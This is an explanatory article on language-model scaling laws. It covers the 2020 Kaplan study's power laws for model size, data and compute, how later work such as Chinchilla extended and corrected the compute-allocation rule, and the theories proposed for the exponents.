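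Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings (explained below), and their datasets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. They also varied the models' depth and width, the batch size and the length of the passages the models read. A standard run took 250,000 steps, each on a batch of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. That is 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the full dataset. Repeating a run with a different random start changed the final loss by roughly 0.02 to 0.05, so differences smaller than that mean little.

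### Leaving out the embeddings

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers by looking it up in a table, the embedding matrix. The length of the list is the model's width. A stack of layers then processes these lists, and the number of layers is the model's depth. Kaplan and colleagues counted only the parameters in the layers. In their standard design this number is

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

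The embeddings have one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and one for each of the 1,024 positions in a passage, so they add 51,281 × width. This grows in proportion to the width, while N grows with its square. As a result, embeddings make up most of a small model and very little of a large one, as these four models from the study show:

| Layers | Width | Parameters in the layers (N) | Embedding parameters |
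|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0.39 million | 6.6 million |
| 6 | 4,288 | 1.32 billion | 220 million |
| 48 | 1,600 | 1.47 billion | 82 million |
| 207 | 768 | 1.47 billion | 39 million |

The formula gives 768 parameters for the smallest model, a single layer of width 8, which would also have about 410,000 embedding parameters.

When Kaplan and colleagues plotted the loss against the total number of parameters, models of different depths fell on different curves. Two small models with the same total can have very different numbers of parameters in their layers, depending on their width, and the loss seemed to depend mostly on the parameters in the layers. When the researchers excluded the embedding parameters, the curves merged into one. Only models with fewer than two layers, or with extreme ratios of depth to width, fell far from it. The researchers took the merged curve as a sign that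 embedding matrices could be smaller without hurting performance.

Depth and width hardly mattered once N was fixed. The six-layer model in the table came within 3 per cent of the loss of the 48-layer one, which has the shape of the largest GPT-2. By the study's own law for model size, closing that gap would take nearly 50 per cent more parameters, but it is small for such a drastic change of shape. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research for people working on AI safety, pointed out that an earlier paper by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had also found that, for both language models and image classifiers, it made basically no difference whether extra parameters went into width or depth.

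The type of network mattered more than its shape. Henighan's LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones, where good prediction depends on using more of the preceding text. Kaplan and colleagues also tried transformers that reuse the same parameters across layers. These performed slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than standard transformers given the same compute.

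The trend also held for other kinds of text. Models trained only on WebText2 had a somewhat higher loss on books or Wikipedia, but the gap stayed nearly constant as the models grew. A model's loss on WebText2 roughly predicted its loss on the other texts, regardless of its depth or how long it had trained.

### Three power laws

The study's main results are three formulas, each for a case in which only one thing limits the model:

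L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The law for model size describes models trained on plenty of text until they have almost stopped improving. For the law for dataset size, D, measured in tokens, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of WebText2, ending each run when the test loss stopped falling. The law for compute gives the loss of the best model that can be trained with a given amount of compute, measured in PF-days.

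Kaplan and colleagues adjusted their compute figures because nearly all the runs used the same batch size, which was wastefully large early in training, when the critical batch size is small. They applied the trade-off formula from the 2018 batch-size paper to estimate the minimum compute each run would have needed, with very small batches. C in the formula above is this minimum. Without the adjustment, the exponent was 0.057 instead of 0.050.

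The exponents are small, so progress is steady but expensive:

| Quantity increased | Doubling it cuts the loss by | Tenfold cuts the loss by | Halving the loss takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | 9,000 times as many |
| Data | 6% | 20% | 1,500 times as much |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | a million times as much |

The large constants in the formulas mean little by themselves. Each is the value at which its formula would give a loss of 1, and it would change with a different vocabulary.

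Measurements over a wider range give more reason to trust the laws, because very different formulas can agree over a short one. The law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude and the law for model size over six. The law for data held over little more than two, so it rests on the weakest evidence. Power laws fitted all three trends much better than alternatives such as logarithms. Kaplan and colleagues excluded one-layer models because going from one layer to two produced a visible lump in the curve for compute. They also excluded the largest models from the fit for model size because these had not finished training. They reported that including them changed the results only marginally. They saw no sign of the trends levelling off at the upper end.

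### One formula for size and data

Most real models are short of both parameters and data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the situation to a telescope, with model size as the aperture and data as the exposure time. A wide aperture or a long exposure can each bring out finer detail, and the best image takes both. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a formula for how the two combine, and chose this one:

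L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

Here αN and αD are the exponents for model size and data, and Nc and Dc are the large constants. The researchers wrote down three requirements that a sensible formula should meet and picked a simple formula that met them, rather than deriving one from a theory of how networks learn.

One requirement is that the formula work with different vocabularies. If the tokens are longer pieces of text, there are fewer of them and each is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model understands the text equally well. A change of vocabulary should therefore multiply every loss by roughly the same factor. New values of Nc and Dc can account for any such factor while the exponents stay the same.

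The formula should also agree with the simpler laws at the extremes. With unlimited data, Dc/D vanishes and the two remaining exponents multiply to give (Nc/N)^αN, which is the law for model size. With unlimited model size, the model-size term vanishes and leaves (Dc/D)^αD, the law for data.

The remaining requirement is that when D is very large, the loss should equal a series in whole powers of 1/D (a constant, plus a multiple of 1/D, plus a multiple of 1/D², and so on). A model overfits because its data are a random sample, with accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. The variance of a sample average shrinks in proportion to 1/D, so the damage from overfitting should too. This is why D appears in the formula as plain Dc/D while N carries an exponent. A more symmetrical formula would have broken this rule and needed an extra parameter.

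Kaplan and colleagues said that the series requirement had significantly weaker theoretical support than the other two. It assumes that the limited sample matters more than other sources of noise, such as the finite batch size, and they wrote that they would not have been very confident in it without evidence. They thought the best argument for the formula was that it fitted the data.

Fitting the formula to all the runs gave αN = 0.076, αD = 0.103, Nc = 6.4 × 10¹³ and Dc = 1.8 × 10¹³, slightly different from the values in the separate laws. With these values, the formula gives the following losses. The 10-billion-parameter models are larger than any in the study.

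| Tokens in the dataset | Loss with 1 billion parameters | Loss with 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| 2.2 billion | 2.62 | 2.55 |
| 22 billion | 2.37 | 2.12 |
| Unlimited | 2.32 | 1.95 |

With only 220 million tokens, a tenfold larger model gains almost nothing. With 22 billion tokens its loss is 0.25 lower than the smaller model's, and unlimited data would lower it by a further 0.17. The smaller model would gain only 0.05 from unlimited data, a penalty of about 2 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues worked out how much data keeps the penalty at this level:

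D ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

A model with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion tokens, roughly the size of WebText2, and a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data. The formula failed on the smallest datasets, of around 20 million tokens, where one pass through the data takes only 40 steps and overfitting begins very early.

Researchers still argue about how model size and data combine to affect loss. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study replaced the 2020 formula with a simpler one that adds a term for model size, a term for data and a constant. Under that formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two sets of training runs, 538 in all, and found instead that increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate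 gains combined. They returned to raising the whole sum to a power, as in 2020, but kept Chinchilla's constant and its separate exponents for size and data. Their version cut the prediction error to between a third and two-thirds of Chinchilla's.

The 2020 formula has done badly in another recent test. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits scaling laws to runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then uses them to predict runs with other ratios. It reports that the 2020 formula explained on average 50 per cent of the variation in the new runs, against 78 per cent for Chinchilla's. Some of the error came from fits in which the software never moved Nc and Dc from their starting values. Together, the two studies support the idea that model size and data interact, but not the exact form the 2020 formula gives that interaction.

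### Dividing a compute budget

A fixed amount of compute can pay for a larger model or for longer training. To find the best division, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss after S steps, assuming that the data never run out:

L(N, S) = (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76

Nc is 6.5 × 10¹³ and Sc is about 2,100. The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained forever, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. S is the number of steps the run would need with very large batches, again estimated with the 2018 formula. The fit was good except at the very start of training.

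They also needed the critical batch size. Measuring it for two models, they found that it depended on the loss and not on the model's size, as in 2018, and fitted another power law:

B = 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens

That is about 260,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and a million at a loss of 3.

Compute is proportional to N × B × S. Suppose that someone with a fixed budget makes the model 1 per cent larger and so has to train it for 1 per cent fewer steps. The first term of L(N, S) falls by 0.077 per cent and the second rises by 0.76 per cent. At the best size these changes cancel out:

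0.077 × (first term) = 0.76 × (second term)

The batch size depends on the loss, but this doesn't affect the result, because at the best model size, a small change in N leaves the loss the same. The second term must therefore be about a tenth of the first, so training should stop when the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level the model would eventually reach.

At the time, researchers usually trained their models until the loss had nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues treated 2 per cent above the final loss as the typical stopping point. By their formulas, a model 2.7 times larger, stopped at 10 per cent above its own final loss, would reach the same loss in 7.7 times fewer steps and with 65 per cent less compute.

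The same condition shows how each quantity should grow. Since the two terms always make up the same shares of the loss, each of them is proportional to L, which gives:

N ∝ L^(−13.0), S ∝ L^(−1.3), B ∝ L^(−4.8)

Multiplying these gives C ∝ L^(−19.1), or L ∝ C^(−0.052), close to the exponent of 0.050 that the researchers had measured directly. The best model size should grow as C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68. The paper gives this predicted exponent as 0.71, apparently because it uses slightly different values for the compute exponent.

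Kaplan and colleagues then checked the prediction by finding which of their models had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.73. With this measured value, extra compute divides up as follows:

| Quantity | Exponent | With 10 times the compute | With a billion times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.73 | 5.4 times | 3.7 million times |
| Tokens processed | 0.27 | 1.9 times | 270 times |
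| of which batch size | 0.24 | 1.7 times | 145 times |
| of which steps | 0.03 | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |

Nearly all the extra compute should go into a larger model. Most of the extra data can go into larger batches, which many machines can process in parallel, so the number of training steps hardly rises. The exponent relating steps to compute was so small that the researchers thought it might be zero.

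The study recommended spending so much of the compute budget on larger models because they needed less data to reach a given loss. A very large model needed almost 100 times less than the smallest ones. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", though the Chinchilla study later found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Under the 2020 rule, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the recommended size would need only 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss.

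### A contradiction in the laws

The rule for dividing compute has an awkward consequence, which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out themselves. It increases the data very slowly, while the law for compute has the loss falling at a steady rate. But the law for data sets a limit on how low the loss can go with a given number of tokens, however large the model. At some point the two must conflict. The table shows this with the constants from the paper's summary of its results:

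| Compute (PF-days) | Best model size | Tokens used | Loss by the law for compute | Lowest loss possible with those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1 million | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the law for compute predicts a loss of 1.33, but the law for data predicts a loss of at least 1.49 with the amount of data used. At least one of the laws must fail before that point.

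Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the crossing occurs at about 10⁴ PF-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate is sensitive to the constants used. Those in the table put the crossing at about 11,000 PF-days. Elsewhere the paper gives a slightly different formula for the tokens used, with 4 × 10¹⁰ in place of 2 × 10¹⁰ and an exponent of 0.26 in place of 0.27, which moves the crossing to about 106,000 PF-days.

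The researchers conjectured from this contradiction that the crossing might mark the point where transformers have learned everything that can reliably be learned from text. The loss there, 1.7, would then be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, the part that no model can predict. A model with that loss gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 18 per cent.

Later the same year, the group returned to the problem with small images, where training takes less compute. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) observed that some crossing was inevitable, because power laws are straight lines on logarithmic axes and two lines with different slopes have to meet. They suggested a more ordinary explanation, that larger models come closer to learning all they can from each example the first time they see it. Once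 a single pass through the data is nearly enough, a larger model can't learn much more efficiently, and lowering the loss further requires more data. The law for compute would then bend and follow the law for data.

The blogger nostalgebraist explained this in *the scaling inconsistency* by comparing a model to a machine that extracts stone from a quarry. While the machine is inefficient, building a better one yields more stone. No machine can extract more stone than the quarry holds, so eventually the owner needs a bigger quarry. The advice to stop 10 per cent above the final loss stops applying at the same point, because a very efficient model would already be within 10 per cent of that loss after its first pass through the data.

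GPT-3 came close to the predicted crossing. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, using 3,640 PF-days, according to the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The power law for compute held over two more orders of magnitude, with at most a slight departure. Developers have since used far more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million PF-days, which is hundreds of times the compute at the predicted crossing.

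Models kept improving well beyond the crossing at 10⁴ PF-days. Developers were by then training on much more text than the 2020 rule recommends. The estimate of entropy is harder to judge. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful figure for language even from GPT-3's results. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, list two later estimates of the lowest possible loss, 1.69 from the original Chinchilla study and 1.82 from a reanalysis of it. Both are near the 2020 study's 1.7, but they refer to different text and a different vocabulary, so the agreement may be luck.

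### The ideal gas and the missing theory

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The gas law works for almost any thin gas, whatever its molecules are like. Similarly, the scaling laws predict a transformer's loss from a few large-scale quantities, without using most details of its design.

Physicists found the gas laws by experiment and only later used statistical mechanics to explain them by the motion of molecules. Kaplan and McCandlish's team hoped for a similar explanation of the scaling laws, "a 'statistical mechanics' underlying the 'thermodynamics' we have observed". Such a theory might give more precise predictions and, above all, show where the laws stop working. The comparison is loose in that the constant in the gas law is the same for every gas, while the constants in the scaling laws change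 with the vocabulary. The researchers also did not know which of their results would hold for data other than text. The theory is still unsettled, and *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) treats a thermodynamics or statistical mechanics of neural networks as a tempting speculation.

Kaplan and colleagues borrowed another idea from physics, "more is different", the title of a well-known essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. A smooth fall in the loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, just as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions drove it. They had measured only the loss, and said it would be important to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks.

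An appendix lists six caveats, starting with the lack of a theory to explain the scaling laws. The researchers called the laws for model size and compute "especially mysterious" and wrote that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust any of the laws. They were not particularly confident in the formula for the critical batch size outside the range they had measured. They had not studied small datasets thoroughly or tried different ways of reducing overfitting, which could have changed the results for dataset size.

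The study's compute estimate also left out some of the computation needed to read long passages. The researchers expected this to matter only when a passage is very long compared with the model's width. But with passages of 1,024 tokens, the omitted computation exceeds what they counted for any model with a width below about 85, including the very smallest.

The other two caveats concern tuning. Kaplan and colleagues might have overlooked an important setting, such as the size of the random numbers that a network starts with. They also had not tried higher learning rates for short runs, which might have worked better. This could have affected the rule for dividing compute, because the rule depends on comparing short runs with long ones. But Pearce and Song later traced most of the rule's error to the small size of the models combined with the decision to leave out the embedding parameters,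 a choice that the appendix does not mention.

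## How later studies extended and corrected the scaling laws

The January 2020 formulas described text models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Over the following year, the same researchers tested them on a model more than a hundred times larger, on images, video and mathematics, and on models trained first on English and then on computer code. Kaplan also worked on theories of why the loss follows power laws. The predictions of the loss held up well, but the rule for dividing compute between model size and data did not, and a team at DeepMind replaced it in 2022.

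### GPT-3 as a test

OpenAI designed the GPT-3 training runs partly to test the power law. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers added six tiny models to the plot of loss against compute, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The lowest loss at each level of compute stayed close to the power law.

Henighan and colleagues fit these results with the formula (3.47 × 10⁸ / C)^0.048, which is very close to the original (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050. For GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days, the original formula gives a loss of 1.76 and the new one gives 1.73. The comparison is rough because C is the minimum compute a run would need in the original formula and the compute actually spent in the new one. The training text and passage length also differed.

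The runs also helped show whether a lower loss makes a model more useful, a question the 2020 study had left open. On most tasks, results improved fairly smoothly with size, and larger models often gained more from seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Even the largest model did badly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

OpenAI followed the 2020 rule in choosing to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. The GPT-3 model with about 3 billion parameters was almost ten times larger than RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, yet each took about 50 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. But OpenAI trained each of the eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether a smaller model trained on more text would have outperformed the largest one with the same compute.

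### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 Henighan and colleagues reported training the same type of network on other data. Their transformers predicted images pixel by pixel, videos frame by frame, images together with captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. Of the 19 authors, Henighan ran the image and video experiments and maintained the code for running and analysing them. Kaplan ran the mathematics experiments, wrote the paper, and led the research with McCandlish. Amodei had argued for a broad study.

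For most of these data the loss visibly levelled off, so the formula needed a constant:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is model size or compute. The researchers called L∞ the irreducible loss and interpreted it as the entropy of the data. The other term, the reducible loss, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

| Data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Growth of best model size |
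|---|---|---|---|
| Language (no constant) | 0.070 | 0.048 | C^0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.24 | 0.19 | C^0.64 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | C^0.75 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.13 | 0.10 | C^0.65 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | C^0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.16 | 0.17 | C^0.69 |

The exponents for language are not directly comparable with the others, which describe only the reducible part of the loss.

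The smallest images gave the best evidence for interpreting L∞ as the entropy of the data. The researchers added the loss over all the pixels and estimated an entropy of 602 per image from the trend in compute and 599 from the trend in data. Models with about a billion parameters had losses within a few units of these estimates. The mathematics results fit the interpretation less well. The question fully determines the answer, so the entropy should be zero, but the fits to the harder problems gave L∞ values of 0.28 and 0.14.

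Further improvement was still useful when a model's loss was close to its floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognise objects, the error rate kept falling as a power law in model size, well past the point where the original loss had begun to flatten. In mathematics, larger models did better only because they reached a lower loss on the training problems. A small model and a large one with the same training loss did about equally well on harder problems.

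The researchers were most surprised by the last column of the table, which showed that the best model size grew with compute (C) as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data. This seemed to confirm that most extra compute should go into larger models.

### From English to Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much a model gains from earlier training on a different kind of text. The other two authors were Henighan and McCandlish. They trained models on English, trained them further on Python code (a step called fine-tuning), and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. They defined the effective data transferred, D_T, as the extra Python that a Python-only model would need to reach the same loss. Where Python was scarce, they found

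D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning. In one case, a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the measured curves put the transfer at about 1,000 times the Python it had seen. The formula gives about 475 times, so it is out by a factor of two there. It also implies that making the model ten times larger is worth about as much as collecting 100 times more Python.

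Pre-training on English could also harm small models. When Python data was plentiful, they did worse than small models trained only on Python, an effect the researchers called ossification. They had not tuned the training settings for fine-tuning, so better settings might remove the effect. They had also tested only one target language. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) covered several datasets and modelled the loss directly instead of converting it into an amount of data.

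### Theories of the exponent

None of these experiments explained why the loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), working in the physics department at Johns Hopkins, proposed an answer in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Data with thousands of numbers per example may vary in only a few independent ways. Photographs of one face, for instance, might differ only in the angle of the head and the position of the lamp. Such data lie on a surface, or manifold, with few dimensions, and the network approximates a function on that manifold.

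Suppose that the manifold is a square, so its dimension d is 2, and that the network divides it into 100 smaller squares with sides of 0.1. Within each one it approximates the function by a flat plane, as networks built from a common type of unit do. The error of a flat approximation to a smooth curve grows as the square of the distance, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to the fourth power of the side. Halving the side takes four times as many squares and cuts the loss to a sixteenth. In d dimensions, halving the side takes 2^d times as many pieces. If the number of pieces is proportional to the number of parameters,

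L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The theory predicts an exponent close to 4/d in ordinary cases, but this is strictly a lower bound, because a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. The theory would explain why power laws persist over such a wide range of model sizes, since with many dimensions even a modest gain in resolution takes an enormous increase in parameters. It would also explain why different types of network have similar exponents on the same data.

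To test this, Sharma and Kaplan had to measure the dimension d separately. They took the numbers in a trained network's last hidden layer for many examples, and compared each example's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. The second neighbour is typically 41 per cent further away in two dimensions, but less than 1 per cent further in 90 dimensions, so they could estimate d from the ratios.

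The prediction fitted almost exactly when the researchers controlled the data by training networks to reproduce the outputs of a random network with 2 to 19 inputs. It also fitted fairly well for small image classifiers, but not for language. The language exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension was at least 90, which would give an exponent of 0.044 or less. The observed exponent still satisfies the bound, but by such a wide margin that it is weak support for the theory. Sharma and Kaplan suggested that a language model may never represent the whole manifold in one layer, or may mix several manifolds together. Either would inflate the measured dimension, but they did not test these explanations.

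Sharma and Kaplan then joined Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer and Jaehoon Lee on *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which divides scaling into four cases:

| What grows | The other resource stays fixed (variance-limited) | The other resource is plentiful (resolution-limited) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loss approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks as 1/D | Loss falls with an exponent that depends on the data |
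| Model size | Loss approaches a limit, and the gap shrinks as 1/width | Loss falls with an exponent that depends on the data |

The variance-limited cases need little theory. For data, the 1/D scaling follows from the same argument about random samples that the 2020 study used to design its formula for size and data. The resolution-limited cases are the ones that matter for large language models, and the theory for them again depends on the manifold argument.

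*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that the two kinds of scaling are not separate regimes. In the simple models it analyses, both occur at once: the exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data, while the exponent for the plentiful one is 1. The manifold is also only one candidate explanation of resolution-limited scaling. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three, and *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) describes it as unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

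### Chinchilla

By 2021 the largest language models had more parameters than GPT-3 but no more training data. Jurassic, with 178 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) asked whether DeepMind could have used Gopher's compute better.

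They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. For the second estimate they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss traced out a valley, with models too small on one side and too short of data on the other, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

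L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is proportional to N × D, so for a fixed amount of compute, making the model 1 per cent larger means using 1 per cent less data. At the best split, the benefit of the larger model equals the harm from using less data, so α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The best model size therefore grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

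The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against 0.73 in 2020. The difference compounds quickly:

| Increase in compute | 2020 rule: parameters | 2020 rule: tokens | 2022 rule: parameters | 2022 rule: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 830 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

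For Gopher's budget of about 6,700 PF-days, the 2020 rule would give a model of roughly 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on how one counts compute, which means Gopher was too small by that rule. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that it was at least four times too large. They used the same budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent to Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 subjects. On BIG-bench, another collection of tasks, it did worse on only four of 62. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

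Training Chinchilla tested the new rule directly, but only at one compute budget. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some test material. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore put less weight on the comparisons of loss.

Their third method also had a problem, since its estimate of 0.46 came with an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the other two estimates. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and questioned both the fitted values and the ranges. The corrected values imply an exponent of 0.51, which strengthened the case for equal growth.

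### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. The 2020 study used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models, and estimated the losses of shorter runs from measurements partway through. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than short runs with their own schedules would have reached. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not shown that this changed the best split between model size and training data.

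Two studies in 2024 found that it hardly did. Pearce and Song worked mainly from the published formulas. They blamed the decision to leave the embeddings out of the parameter count, and approximated the full count for Chinchilla's family of models as

total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters in the layers. When N rises tenfold from 1 million to 10 million, the total rises only 3.5 times, from 5.7 to 20 million. When N rises from 1 billion to 10 billion, the total rises 9.6 times. Small models therefore seem to grow much faster if one counts only the layers. Leaving the embeddings out of the compute also makes the smallest models look cheaper than they are, which favours them at low budgets and steepens the trend further.

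Pearce and Song then assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct, simulated 20 models across the 2020 study's range of sizes, and counted parameters and compute as that study had. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of Chinchilla's constants they used. They checked this by training five very small models with up to 4.6 million parameters. Including embeddings in the counts gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving them out gave 0.74.

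In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its suspected faults one by one, using more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that the 2020 researchers had found before adjusting for batch size.

| Change | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
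|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer instead, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first change again concerns the embedding table. Looking up a token in it takes almost no compute, but the 2020 models also used it at the end to score all 50,257 possible next tokens, which takes a lot. Porian and colleagues suggested that the 2020 team may have left out the compute for scoring because the table was shared. In Porian and colleagues' own models, scoring accounted for about 10 per cent of the compute in the largest and about 90 per cent in the smallest.

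Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. The 2020 study used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For a small model, the warm-up alone could be longer than the ideal training run, so the model had to train past that point to finish warming up. This made small models seem to need a lot of data, and therefore made the need for data seem to grow slowly as compute increased.

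The last change dealt mainly with batch size. At about 524,000 tokens per step, the small models reached their budgets after only a few hundred steps. The 2020 study's own adjustment for this had lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues instead chose the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. They reached an exponent of 0.50 without lowering the learning rate during training, which rules out DeepMind's explanation as the main cause, although lowering it did improve the loss.

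The two studies agree that the uncounted embeddings were the largest single cause. Porian and colleagues have the better evidence on the other causes, because Pearce and Song did not identify the warm-up problem and used about a thousandth of the compute. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends, but argued that this was unlikely to have changed the result much.

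Henighan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.7 for every kind of data, but according to Porian and colleagues, that study has the same counting and warm-up problems, which casts doubt on the result. The counting problem should matter less for raw pixels, whose colour values have only 256 levels, so it probably does not explain the whole pattern. Porian and colleagues considered it an open question whether image models follow the 2022 rule.

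### What happened at 10,000 PF-days

The 2020 scaling laws gave contradictory predictions at about 10,000 PF-days of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues had expected them to break down at or before that point. The first sign that they might be failing came at about 6,700 PF-days, the compute used to train DeepMind's Gopher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, fitted power laws to models of 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters and found that Gopher performed worse than they predicted on many kinds of text. Either Gopher had trained on too little data, or the trend itself was bending. Chinchilla's better results with the same compute point to too little data.

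A training run of 10,000 PF-days would use about 240 billion tokens under the 2020 rule and about 1.8 trillion under the 2022 rule. With 1.8 trillion tokens, the lowest loss that the 2020 data law allows drops from 1.67 to about 1.38, well below the 1.68 that the compute law predicts. The lines for the two laws also become nearly parallel, so they no longer cross at any realistic scale. The calculation is rough because the two studies used different text and vocabularies, but it suggests that the predicted breakdown came mostly from the mistaken 2020 rule.

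Henighan and colleagues had guessed that the best split of compute between model size and data might change near the crossing at 10,000 PF-days. In DeepMind's experiments with fixed compute budgets, the best split was already about equal between 0.07 and 35 PF-days, so it didn't have to change at the crossing. Later models kept improving beyond that point.

### Scaling laws since Chinchilla

Later work supports much of the 2020 study. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that, for models that predict tokens one after another, the lowest loss and the best model size at each level of compute still approximately follow power laws. Hoffmann and colleagues also agreed that the best use of compute is to stop training well before the loss stops falling.

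The line for loss against compute starts to curve at higher budgets, and researchers now usually add a constant to the formula to represent the irreducible loss, as Henighan and colleagues did for images. The exponent then describes only the part of the loss that can still fall, so it is larger. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.1 in their tuned runs, twice the 2020 value.

Developers no longer follow either rule closely. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had used 1 to 2. Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train smaller models on far more text than the ratio calls for, because smaller models are cheaper to use.

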